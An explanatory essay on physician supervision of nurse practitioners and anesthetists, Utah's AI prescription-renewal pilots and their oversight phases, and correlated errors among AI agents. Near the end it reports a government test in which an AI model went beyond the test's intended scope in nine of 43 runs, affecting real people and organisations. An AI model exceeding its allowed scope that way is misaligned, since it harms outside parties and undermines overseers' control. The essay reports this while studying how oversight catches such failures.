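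He also objected that the paper defined full practice authority inaccurately. Brooks does not report the details, but it is fair to question how independent these NPs were. The departments had to keep at least one physician on duty at all times, so an NP could usually ask for help. Chan and Chen looked for signs that this mattered and found none. NPs' patients did no better when the physicians on duty were better, and physicians' own patients did no worse when NPs were around. If NPs had relied heavily on physicians, at least one of these differences would probably have appeared.

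AANP pointed to two other studies in reply. In a Californian emergency department, NPs who assessed patients on arrival did not order excessive tests compared with physicians in the same role. At a trauma centre, adding round-the-clock NP coverage shortened stays. Both studies suggest that NPs can be useful in emergency care, but the NPs had a particular role and did not manage the whole visit. As Brooks observes, neither these studies nor Chan and Chen's compared supervised NPs with unsupervised ones.

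Chan himself cautioned in an interview with Smith (*Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*) that a job title is only a "coarse signal of productivity" and that the results might not apply to primary care. He also said he would like researchers to find out whether "collaboration or supervision helps."

The study gives a rough upper limit on what supervision could save in these departments. Chan and Chen put the cost of a hospital stay at $19,220, so one extra stay for every 400 patients costs about $48 a patient. Adding the $66 in emergency costs brings the gap to about $114 a patient, not counting the harm to patients. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a supervisor who closed the whole gap could spend about 45 minutes on each patient before the cost exceeded the saving, and one who closed a tenth of it could spend less than five minutes.

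### States that dropped supervision of nurse anesthetists

Researchers have mostly studied changes in the law to learn what supervision adds. Medicare requires a physician, who can be the surgeon, to supervise nurse anesthetists, but since November 2001 governors have been able to opt their states out of this rule. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, studied the 14 states that had opted out by 2005. They used Medicare bills for 481,440 hospital stays from 1999 to 2005 and adjusted for the patients' age, sex and race and the complexity of the procedure.

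The table gives the odds of death and complications in these states, relative to patients of anesthesiologists who worked alone in other states:

| Who gave the anesthetic | Death, before and after opting out | Complications, before and after opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist without an anesthesiologist | 0.65, then 0.69 | 0.80, then 0.81 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 0.80, then 0.79 | 0.82, then 0.82 |
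| Both together | 0.71, then 0.57 | 0.93, then 0.90 |

None of the changes in deaths was statistically significant. Dulisse and Cromwell concluded that opting out had not harmed patients and recommended that Medicare drop the requirement everywhere. American Medical News (2010) reported that two more states had opted out by November 2010.

Anesthesiologists had opposed the policy from the start, arguing that they give better care, and they could fairly object to the study's conclusion on several grounds. AANA, the nurse anesthetists' association, paid for the research, although the investigators took sole responsibility for the results. Nurses working without an anesthesiologist also had simpler cases, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that difference. Bills show who charged for an anesthetic, but not whether an anesthesiologist came in to help when a patient's blood pressure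 fell.

The study also included so few deaths that it could easily have missed a 20% increase. By a rough calculation from the published figures, nurse anesthetists gave about 6,000 of the anesthetics without an anesthesiologist after their states opted out, and about 130 of those patients died from any cause.

A more basic problem is that opting out may have changed very little. The share of operations in which a nurse anesthetist worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the opt-out states, but it rose about as much in the other states, from 7% to 12%. Hospitals in opt-out states could still require supervision. In the other states, the supervisor could be a surgeon who, as Dulisse and Cromwell acknowledge, would largely defer to the anesthetist. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an attentive supervisor leaves, though it is decent evidence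 that opting out did no great harm.

Opting out of the supervision rule seems to have made surgery neither easier to get nor cheaper, though we might expect one or the other if the rule had been holding nurse anesthetists back. Medical Xpress' *Neither increased access nor reduced costs achieved in states that 'opt-out'* (2017) describes a study that found little or no effect on access to surgery and, in some cases, higher inpatient costs.

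### States that gave NPs independence

There is more research on NP independence laws. Most studies compare the change in patient outcomes in a state that loosened its law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. For example, if avoidable hospitalisations fall from 50 to 44 per 10,000 people in the first state and from 50 to 47 in the others, the estimated effect of the law is three fewer per 10,000. This method removes national trends, but the estimate can be wrong if the state made another change at the same time, such as expanding public insurance.

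*Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) estimates the effects of letting nurse practitioners practise and prescribe without physician oversight by using the different dates on which states allowed it. After states made this change, people had routine checkups more often and the quality of care improved. Patients with conditions that regular care can control, such as asthma, visited emergency departments less often.

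Chan and Chen cite Alexander and Schnell's (2019) study of laws on prescribing and mental health as evidence of better access and outcomes. Such laws could plausibly help in mental health care, since many areas have few psychiatrists and a patient who can't find a prescriber may get no treatment.

Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that where states restricted NPs' prescribing, NPs earned less, physicians earned more, and a routine checkup for a healthy child cost 3% to 16% more. They found no sign that the restrictions affected infant mortality. That is reassuring, but infant mortality is not a sensitive measure, because few infant deaths depend on whether an NP can prescribe alone.

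Research published in 2025 mostly finds that nurse practitioner independence helps patients or saves money. *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws* (Wallace, Bhai and Hughes, 2025) found that full practice authority cut the total cost of care for people with type 2 diabetes by about 20% in urban areas. A study in the September 2025 *Journal of Health Economics*, as summarised by the Cato Institute, followed 22 states from 2010 to 2019 and found that full practice authority reduced avoidable hospitalisations for diabetes and other chronic conditions, most consistently among people with private insurance. The remaining hospital stays were longer, perhaps because the patients who now avoided hospital were healthier.

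*The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* reports that parents rated their children's health more highly after states granted nurse practitioners independence. Parents' ratings measure health less directly than hospital records do, and a parent may give a better rating simply because appointments have become easier to get.

Independence can also change which patients NPs see. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) found that after states granted full practice authority, patients with several chronic conditions shifted from physicians towards NPs, and diagnoses of common chronic diseases rose. A researcher who compared NPs' patients before and after such a law could mistake this shift for worse care. Diagnoses may have risen because clinicians found illnesses they used to miss or because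 more people were ill.

Other studies found little effect of any kind. *How Does Provider Supply and Regulation Influence Health Care Market* (Stange, 2013) found that growth in the number of NPs and PAs had a minimal effect on office-based care overall. Kurtzman and colleagues compared NPs in community health centres across states and found that outcomes did not vary with the restrictions on their practice, according to Medical Xpress (2017). This study comes closer than most to measuring what supervision adds, but the investigators did not assign NPs to work with or without supervision, so other differences between the states could have affected the result.

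### Why both sets of findings can be right

Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners did worse than physicians, while most studies of law changes found no harm or some benefit. These findings are compatible for at least three reasons.

First, a law can change without much change in daily work. Some nurse practitioners in states that require supervision have supervisors who rarely read their charts, and some in states that don't still ask a physician about hard cases. Suppose a new law ends real supervision for only 5% of patients, and their rate of serious complications rises by 20% as a result. The rate for the whole population would rise by only 1%. A study of state averages would probably miss that, even though the affected patients would be considerably worse off.

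Second, better access can outweigh lower skill. Suppose that out of 1,000 people with diabetes, 700 see a physician and 300 see nobody. Each year, 5% of people under a physician's care are hospitalised for a preventable reason, as are 6% of those under an NP's care and 10% of those with no care. Before NPs can practise independently, 65 people are hospitalised, 35 of them physicians' patients and 30 with no care. If an NP then opens a practice and takes on 150 of the people who had no care, the total falls to 59, even though the NP's patients are hospitalised 20% more often than they would be under a physician.

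If some of the physicians' patients also switch to the NP, part of this gain disappears. Each person who goes from no care to an NP lowers the expected number of hospitalisations by 0.04, and each who switches from a physician raises it by 0.01, so it would take 600 switches to cancel the benefit of the 150 new patients. The real numbers will differ from place to place. Independence has a smaller potential benefit and a larger potential harm where most people already have a physician, because fewer people can gain care and more can switch.

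The choice of comparison matters because a physician in the next room is a realistic alternative for many patients in a veterans' emergency department, but not for someone in a rural county with no physician taking new patients. Even in an emergency department, hiring NPs in addition to physicians can shorten the wait. Chan and Chen accept that this may be worth the extra cost.

Third, primary care gives an NP more chances to correct a mistake than emergency care does. An NP can adjust a patient's blood pressure medication at the next visit, but may not get another chance after sending home a patient with an early heart attack. Emergency patients are also more complex on average, and Chan and Chen found smaller differences between NPs and physicians in time and cost for simpler patients. But most of the evidence from primary care involved some access to a doctor. Currie and Zhang (2025),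 for example, found that NPs and PAs in veterans' primary care may do no worse than physicians. As Chan and Chen point out, nearly all of Currie and Zhang's data came from before the VHA let NPs practise independently, so the rules still required physician oversight for most of them.

### What the two associations argue

The AMA wants physicians to lead every care team, and its main argument is that they have more training. *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, an article by O'Reilly for the AMA, lists 10,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical education and training for physicians and 500 to 720 for NPs. This difference could matter most when a common symptom has a rare and dangerous cause. The AMA also says that many studies favourable to NPs studied NPs working with physicians, which is true of many of the Cochrane trials. The AMA has committed $1 million a year to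 the partnership that funds campaigns against looser laws.

AANP wants every state to grant NPs full practice authority. Its president at the time, April Kapu, told Brooks that NPs have given safe and cost-effective care for decades in nearly every setting. She also pointed to staff shortages and to more than a billion visits a year, which she took as a sign that people choose to see NPs. AANP's case is strongest where the alternative to an NP is a long wait or no care. The AMA's count of training hours leaves out the years that many NPs spent as registered nurses, though nursing experience isn't the same as practice in diagnosis.

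Both associations use evidence comparing NPs with physicians to argue about supervision. The AMA cites Chan and Chen in support of physician-led care, but their study doesn't show that a physician's supervision would have prevented the extra hospitalisations. AANP cites NPs' good record in support of independence, but part of that record comes from NPs who had a physician to consult. If the supervision states now require adds little, the AMA could be right that physicians are more skilled and AANP could still be right that states should drop the requirement.

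The Cato Institute argues that adults have a right to choose their own clinician whatever the outcome studies show. This argument carries some weight for someone choosing a primary care practice, but less in an emergency department, where patients usually see whoever is free and may not know whether that person is a physician.

### Experiments that would isolate one rule

Even a perfect study of a law change can't show which part of supervision mattered. A full practice law may end the written agreement, the chart review, the monthly fee and the limit on how many NPs a physician oversees, all at once. If patients do no worse afterwards, it may be that none of these rules helped, or that chart review prevented some harm while the fee caused as much by keeping NPs out of places that needed them. A state that knew the second was true could keep the review and abolish the fee.

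Researchers have run trials of how near supervisors should be to trainee doctors, but the evidence on anesthesia ratios is only observational. None of the nurse practitioner studies described here varied co-signature, the supervision ratio or the required hours one at a time.

Testing co-signature would be fairly simple in principle. A large clinic network could randomly assign its NPs to have physicians review 0%, 10% or 20% of their charts, and change nothing else. The investigators would also have to record how long physicians spent on each chart and how often a review changed a patient's care. Otherwise, finding no effect could mean either that careful review doesn't help or that the physicians didn't review carefully.

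Such a trial would need many patients. Suppose that 1.5% of unsupervised NPs' patients have a preventable hospitalisation and that review lowers this to 1.25%, closing a gap as large as the one Chan and Chen found. The trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review closed only half the gap, it would need about 140,000 in each group. Both numbers would be higher in practice because patients of the same NP tend to have similar results. Few clinics could run this trial alone, but the VHA probably could, since Chan and Chen's wider sample had 2.2 million visits in three years.

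The VHA could test ratios in a similar way, by randomly assigning physicians to supervise three NPs or six. It would have to count missed and delayed calls as well as patients' outcomes, because a supervisor can be overloaded for months before anyone is harmed.

Researchers may be able to study hours thresholds without a trial. New York requires an NP to have a written agreement with a physician until she has practiced for 3,600 hours. She is nearly the same clinician at 3,500 hours as at 3,700, so researchers could compare her patients' outcomes shortly before and after she crosses the threshold. If outcomes don't change, they could check whether she had stopped calling the physician before the agreement ended or kept calling afterward. They could repeat the comparison in Colorado at 750 hours and in Arkansas at 6,240. If outcomes worsened at 750 hours but not at 3,600, that would be some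 evidence that Colorado ends supervision too early.

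## AI systems that prescribe and take histories under physician supervision

Utah has started to apply medicine's supervision rules to AI systems. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The pilot launched in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The agreement includes a drug list, escalation rules, chart review and a threshold for reducing supervision. It sets no supervision ratio, so one physician may review any number of renewals.

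The state's Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed the agreement. The office can arrange temporary exemptions from state rules to test AI products. An AI system can't hold a medical licence, so the division promised not to enforce certain licensing rules while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Patients can still sue the company.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

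Suppose a man in Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, describes how he could seek a renewal through Doctronic's AI system. He opens a free account and proves his identity through an outside service. He then photographs his pill bottle, and the system checks that the name on the label is his. It also searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If another doctor has since changed his dose, the system must pass the case to a physician.

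The system then asks him what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and birth control pills. It left out controlled drugs and injections but included apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding.

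The system must also escalate a case when it is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having a complication from the drug. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't define them. Most of these triggers depend on the AI detecting a problem. The Surescripts search is more dependable because it shows a changed dose whether or not the AI has detected a problem. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

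### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

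If reviewers found no errors in 250 cases, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%, or 2.4% if they noticed only half of the errors. This would be weak evidence about any particular drug, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 per drug, and the system could finish the first phase without renewing a blood thinner.

The state has since changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase. The class for blood thinners and similar drugs has only five drugs, so 250 prescriptions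 would be a much better test of it.

The original rule counted patients, but the new one counts prescriptions. Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third prescription. Renewing three drugs for one healthy person is weaker evidence than renewing one drug for each of three people.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass mark. In the first phase, Doctronic must report how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add patient satisfaction, speed, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The office says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a "numeric agreement rate" before it moves on, but the Doctronic agreement doesn't contain one, so it doesn't establish whether, for example, a 15% disagreement rate would count as failure.

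The approval rate is also an odd benchmark for safety, because a system that approved every request would have the highest rate and would be dangerous.

In the third phase, physicians who read 5% of the renewals and noticed half of the errors in them would catch one error in 40. If the system made the same mistake 30 times, they would have a 53% chance of noticing it at least once.

Every renewal carries a physician's name, even in the third phase, when that physician will have seen few of them. The office says the physician approves each refill either directly or through the protocol the AI follows. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, provided she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. She is therefore less exposed to discipline than a physician in Tennessee, where the board may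 discipline physicians over charts they never reviewed.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every case. Fierce Healthcare reports the percentages and notes that the sample was small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
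|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| | The first wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Declined to renew and escalated (28%) | The physician agreed | 193 |
| | The physician thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the first or second agreed with 97%. The higher figure is lenient because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the other 655 cases if she had reviewed them too.

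The results show that the AI didn't approve everything, and that physicians who read the information it had gathered usually reached the same decision. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for a licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some disagreement is normal, since physicians may differ on whether they want a recent blood pressure reading before renewing lisinopril.

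But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the pilot moves to lighter supervision. Even if they were scrupulous, they were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, and automation bias can affect reviewers who have no stake in the result. Nobody has reported planting errors in their queue, so we don't know how many they would have caught. The state has started an independent evaluation.

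The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI didn't ask the right question, the AI and the reviewer could both approve the renewal by mistake. An independent evaluator could look for such errors by comparing a sample of cases with the patients' full medical records.

After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. This is reassuring about the first phase, but physicians were approving every renewal, so the record doesn't show how safe the AI would be alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought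 the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. People had reported round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough histories, but the office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

The state described the system's overcaution as "good" in its slides, but Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Each unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay a patient's drug. If the AI had also approved the 87 requests that physicians thought it should have, its approval rate would have risen from 72% to 81%. But loosening the system could also let through some of the 193 requests it was right to stop. The agreement doesn't specify that the count of reviewed cases would restart after such a change, though the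 earlier results would become a poorer guide to the system's performance.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It was worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

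The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the agencies could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also said the board should have acted through a public meeting. The board only advises the agencies, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself.

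The reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension, since physicians stood between the AI and every patient. It doesn't settle the board's larger objection about what happens when physicians no longer do. It is also hard to know what would count as missing a safety benchmark if the agreement gives no number for it.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists, other physicians and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, was more favourable and called the existing safeguards meaningful. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*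 (2026).

The board and the state's AI office have since set up a joint working group, which also discusses new proposals. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026, though the office can extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running under an agreement.

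### Missing records and riskier drugs

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting metformin, a diabetes drug, every month, but it can't reliably show whether his kidneys have got worse, which could make the drug unsafe. The AI asks about recent tests, but he may not know the results.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) argues that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information too. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests without much individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. Requiring Doctronic to get every patient's record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services. The requirement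 could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults.

The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Old records also matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. The office still recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would ask each patient to share their records or have a free video visit, but the patient could decline both and give a reason. The state's slides list better access to records among the changes to the pilot.

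Part of the office's reasoning was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But metformin is on the list, and the memorandum itself gives it as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. It also proposes extra checks for several other drugs on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the AI would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. Patients would also need current lab results, a visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that.
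- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.
- For prednisone, a steroid, the AI could not renew short courses by itself. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

These rules match supervision to the harm each drug can do, which a single count of 250 patients could not. Regular visits also let a physician notice what the AI's questions missed. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, altogether. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, leaving 190 of the original drugs.

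The office also found that Doctronic, in its terms of service, said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed striking the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Under the office's current public guidance, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

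### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah's second prescribing pilot is narrower, letting an AI system from Legion Health renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce says these are maintenance drugs, none of them controlled substances. As with Doctronic, physicians review every refill at first, and the AI may later send refills straight to the pharmacist.

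Doctronic can also renew antidepressants, so Legion's task isn't new. Legion's shorter list lets reviewers gather more evidence about each drug, but psychiatric renewals are difficult because a patient taking an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since it was prescribed, which can make the drug a poor choice. Pharmacy records may not show the diagnosis, and the patient may not mention it.

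In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually work without human review of each case (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's or Legion's, because Nolla Health's AI diagnoses the patient and starts treatment. The state allows the AI to prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as topical tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients can ask for a free video visit with a physician at any hour.

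Nolla's supervision also loosens in three stages, as Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages in its guidance on pilots that diagnose and treat:

| Stage | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes out, for 250 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
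| Second | Physicians review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| Third | Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A monthly audit covers at least 10% of cases, and physicians review every reported adverse event or disagreement |

Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no mandatory exclusions "across hundreds of cases". The second physician and the pass mark make this stage stricter than Doctronic's, which is sensible because starting a treatment takes more judgement than renewing one.

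A 95% pass mark is better than no pass mark, but any concordance rate depends on how many errors the reviewers notice. If they noticed only half, an AI that erred in 10% of cases could still pass.

Meeting the requirement to miss no exclusions also proves little if only a few patients should have been excluded. If 20 of the early patients should have been turned away and the AI caught all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 14%. Fixed rules reduce this problem because software can reliably reject anyone who enters an age of 17, but it can't ensure that people enter their real age.

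In these pilots, the state also requires a company to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original agreement doesn't automatically restore full review. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and end the agreement if the plan isn't good enough.

Nolla's 12-month term also begins later, when the AI becomes available to customers, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Doctronic's year began at signing, so more than two months of it had passed before its first patient.

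### What Utah's draft law counts as review

On November 24, 2026, the state's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. The office says that the text is "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed clinician must decide on any clinical action.
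- A directive system follows an approved protocol and can act before any clinician looks at the case.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, treat a patient or prescribe a drug with no meaningful review at all.

Only assistive systems could operate without a special agreement like Doctronic's. The classification therefore depends heavily on what "meaningful review" is. The draft requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. It lists five things that don't count:

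- reading some outputs but not others
- reading an output only once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, without judging the output itself
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- review by a clinician who is too rushed, has too long a queue or knows too little about the case to judge it

Doctronic's first phase could pass this test if its physicians have enough time and information. Its second and third phases could not, because physicians would review renewals afterwards or see only a sample. The company would still need an agreement to run those phases, though failing the test doesn't mean they are unsafe. Chart review for nurse practitioners would also fail, since a Tennessee physician who reads 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts up to ten days later is checking a sample after the fact.

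The last item on the list is the hardest to enforce. A state can use timestamps to check whether a physician approved a renewal before it went out, but to judge whether she had enough time, it would have to decide how long a competent review takes. A physician who approves 300 renewals an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is clearly too little. A rate of 30 an hour might be reasonable for simple renewals but too fast for complicated ones. The state could test her review more directly by planting errors in some renewals and checking whether she catches them.

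The draft also changes who pays for mistakes. If a clinician relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong, the court would presume she met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or developer. If a system acts before a clinician reviews the case, the patient could sue whoever controls it, including the developer, for malpractice.

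This presumption could discourage clinicians from asking for better information. A clinician who sees only the AI's recommendation has less chance of catching an error but a better defence in court. Under the draft, however, a review based on too little information wouldn't count as meaningful, so a company that hid the evidence could lose its assistive status.

Juries may also push physicians towards agreeing with AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. Without AI in the case, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to agree with a flag she thinks is wrong. Her agreement rate with the AI would then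 rise without the AI becoming more accurate.

### An AI that takes the history and leaves the decision to a physician

Google researchers have tested a different arrangement, in which a physician decides every case but doesn't have to talk to the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history by text but may not give individual medical advice. A separate part of the system checks its replies for such advice before the patient sees them.

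After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a note with a summary, possible diagnoses and a proposed plan for a primary care physician. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician can read the conversation, edit the note and decide what to tell the patient. She can do this when she has time, so the patient can start the conversation without waiting for her.

The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. They compared it with a group of NPs and PAs and a group of primary care physicians. Like the system, both groups had to consult by text, take a history without giving individual advice, and then write a note for a supervising physician. The researchers randomised the consultations, and the evaluators didn't know who had conducted each one.

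g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions, after the supervising physician's review, were also better when g-AMIE had done the initial work. Supervisors spent less time on each case than physicians had spent on whole consultations in an earlier study of AMIE.

The comparison was probably unfair to the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge. NPs and physicians normally see or hear their patients and can give advice during the consultation. Few have practised taking a full history by text and then withholding their opinion. The study shows that g-AMIE did this task better, but a clinician working in her usual way might have done better than both g-AMIE and the clinicians in the study.

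Taking a history from an actor is also easier in some respects. An actor has a script with the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget a drug, misunderstand a question or leave out something embarrassing. The physician who reviews the note can't examine the patient, so she depends on the history being right. If a patient describes heart pain as indigestion and the AI doesn't ask about exertion, the note may look complete.

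The time saving also needs careful interpretation. A physician should take less time to read a note than to interview the patient herself, whether an AI or an NP wrote the note. The earlier study may also have had different cases and physicians. In a busy clinic, some of the saving could come from physicians skimming the notes.

The better final decisions don't show how well the physicians supervised, since the physicians may have started with better drafts. Researchers could test supervision by planting mistakes in some of g-AMIE's notes and varying how many notes each physician had to review in an hour, to find the rate at which she started to miss more mistakes.

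## How AI agents differ from supervised clinicians

The supervision rules that Utah has borrowed from medicine assume that supervised clinicians make mistakes independently of one another and that each is still the same person a month later. AI agents may share the same mistakes, and an agent may change from one month to the next.

### Copies with the same flaw

Suppose each of 100 clinicians has a 1% chance of believing something dangerously wrong about a drug. On average one of them will, and a colleague may notice that her prescriptions look odd. If a clinic instead runs 100 copies of one AI agent, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the false belief and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number with the false belief is still one, but all the harm would come at once, and the copies would be unlikely to notice each other's mistakes.

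Shared flaws make requests for help coincide, and they also make a clean record less informative. Suppose an agent pays 300 invoices correctly, but they come from only 10 suppliers, and whether the agent can read an invoice depends only on the supplier's layout. The record then amounts to 10 independent cases, too few to rule out that the agent would fail with a quarter of all suppliers.

Copying can also reduce the number of reviews needed. A supervisor who has checked 300 cases from one nurse practitioner knows little about the next, so checking 100 nurse practitioners to the same standard takes 30,000 reviews. If 100 copies of an agent have the same instructions, tools and kind of work, 300 reviews can cover them all.

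Copies of the same model don't always behave the same way, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who ran the test once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and someone who ran it ten times would still have had about a 10% chance of missing the problem.

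A company may not avoid shared errors by having another developer's model check the work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much always depends on what we expect independent models to do and which questions we ask.

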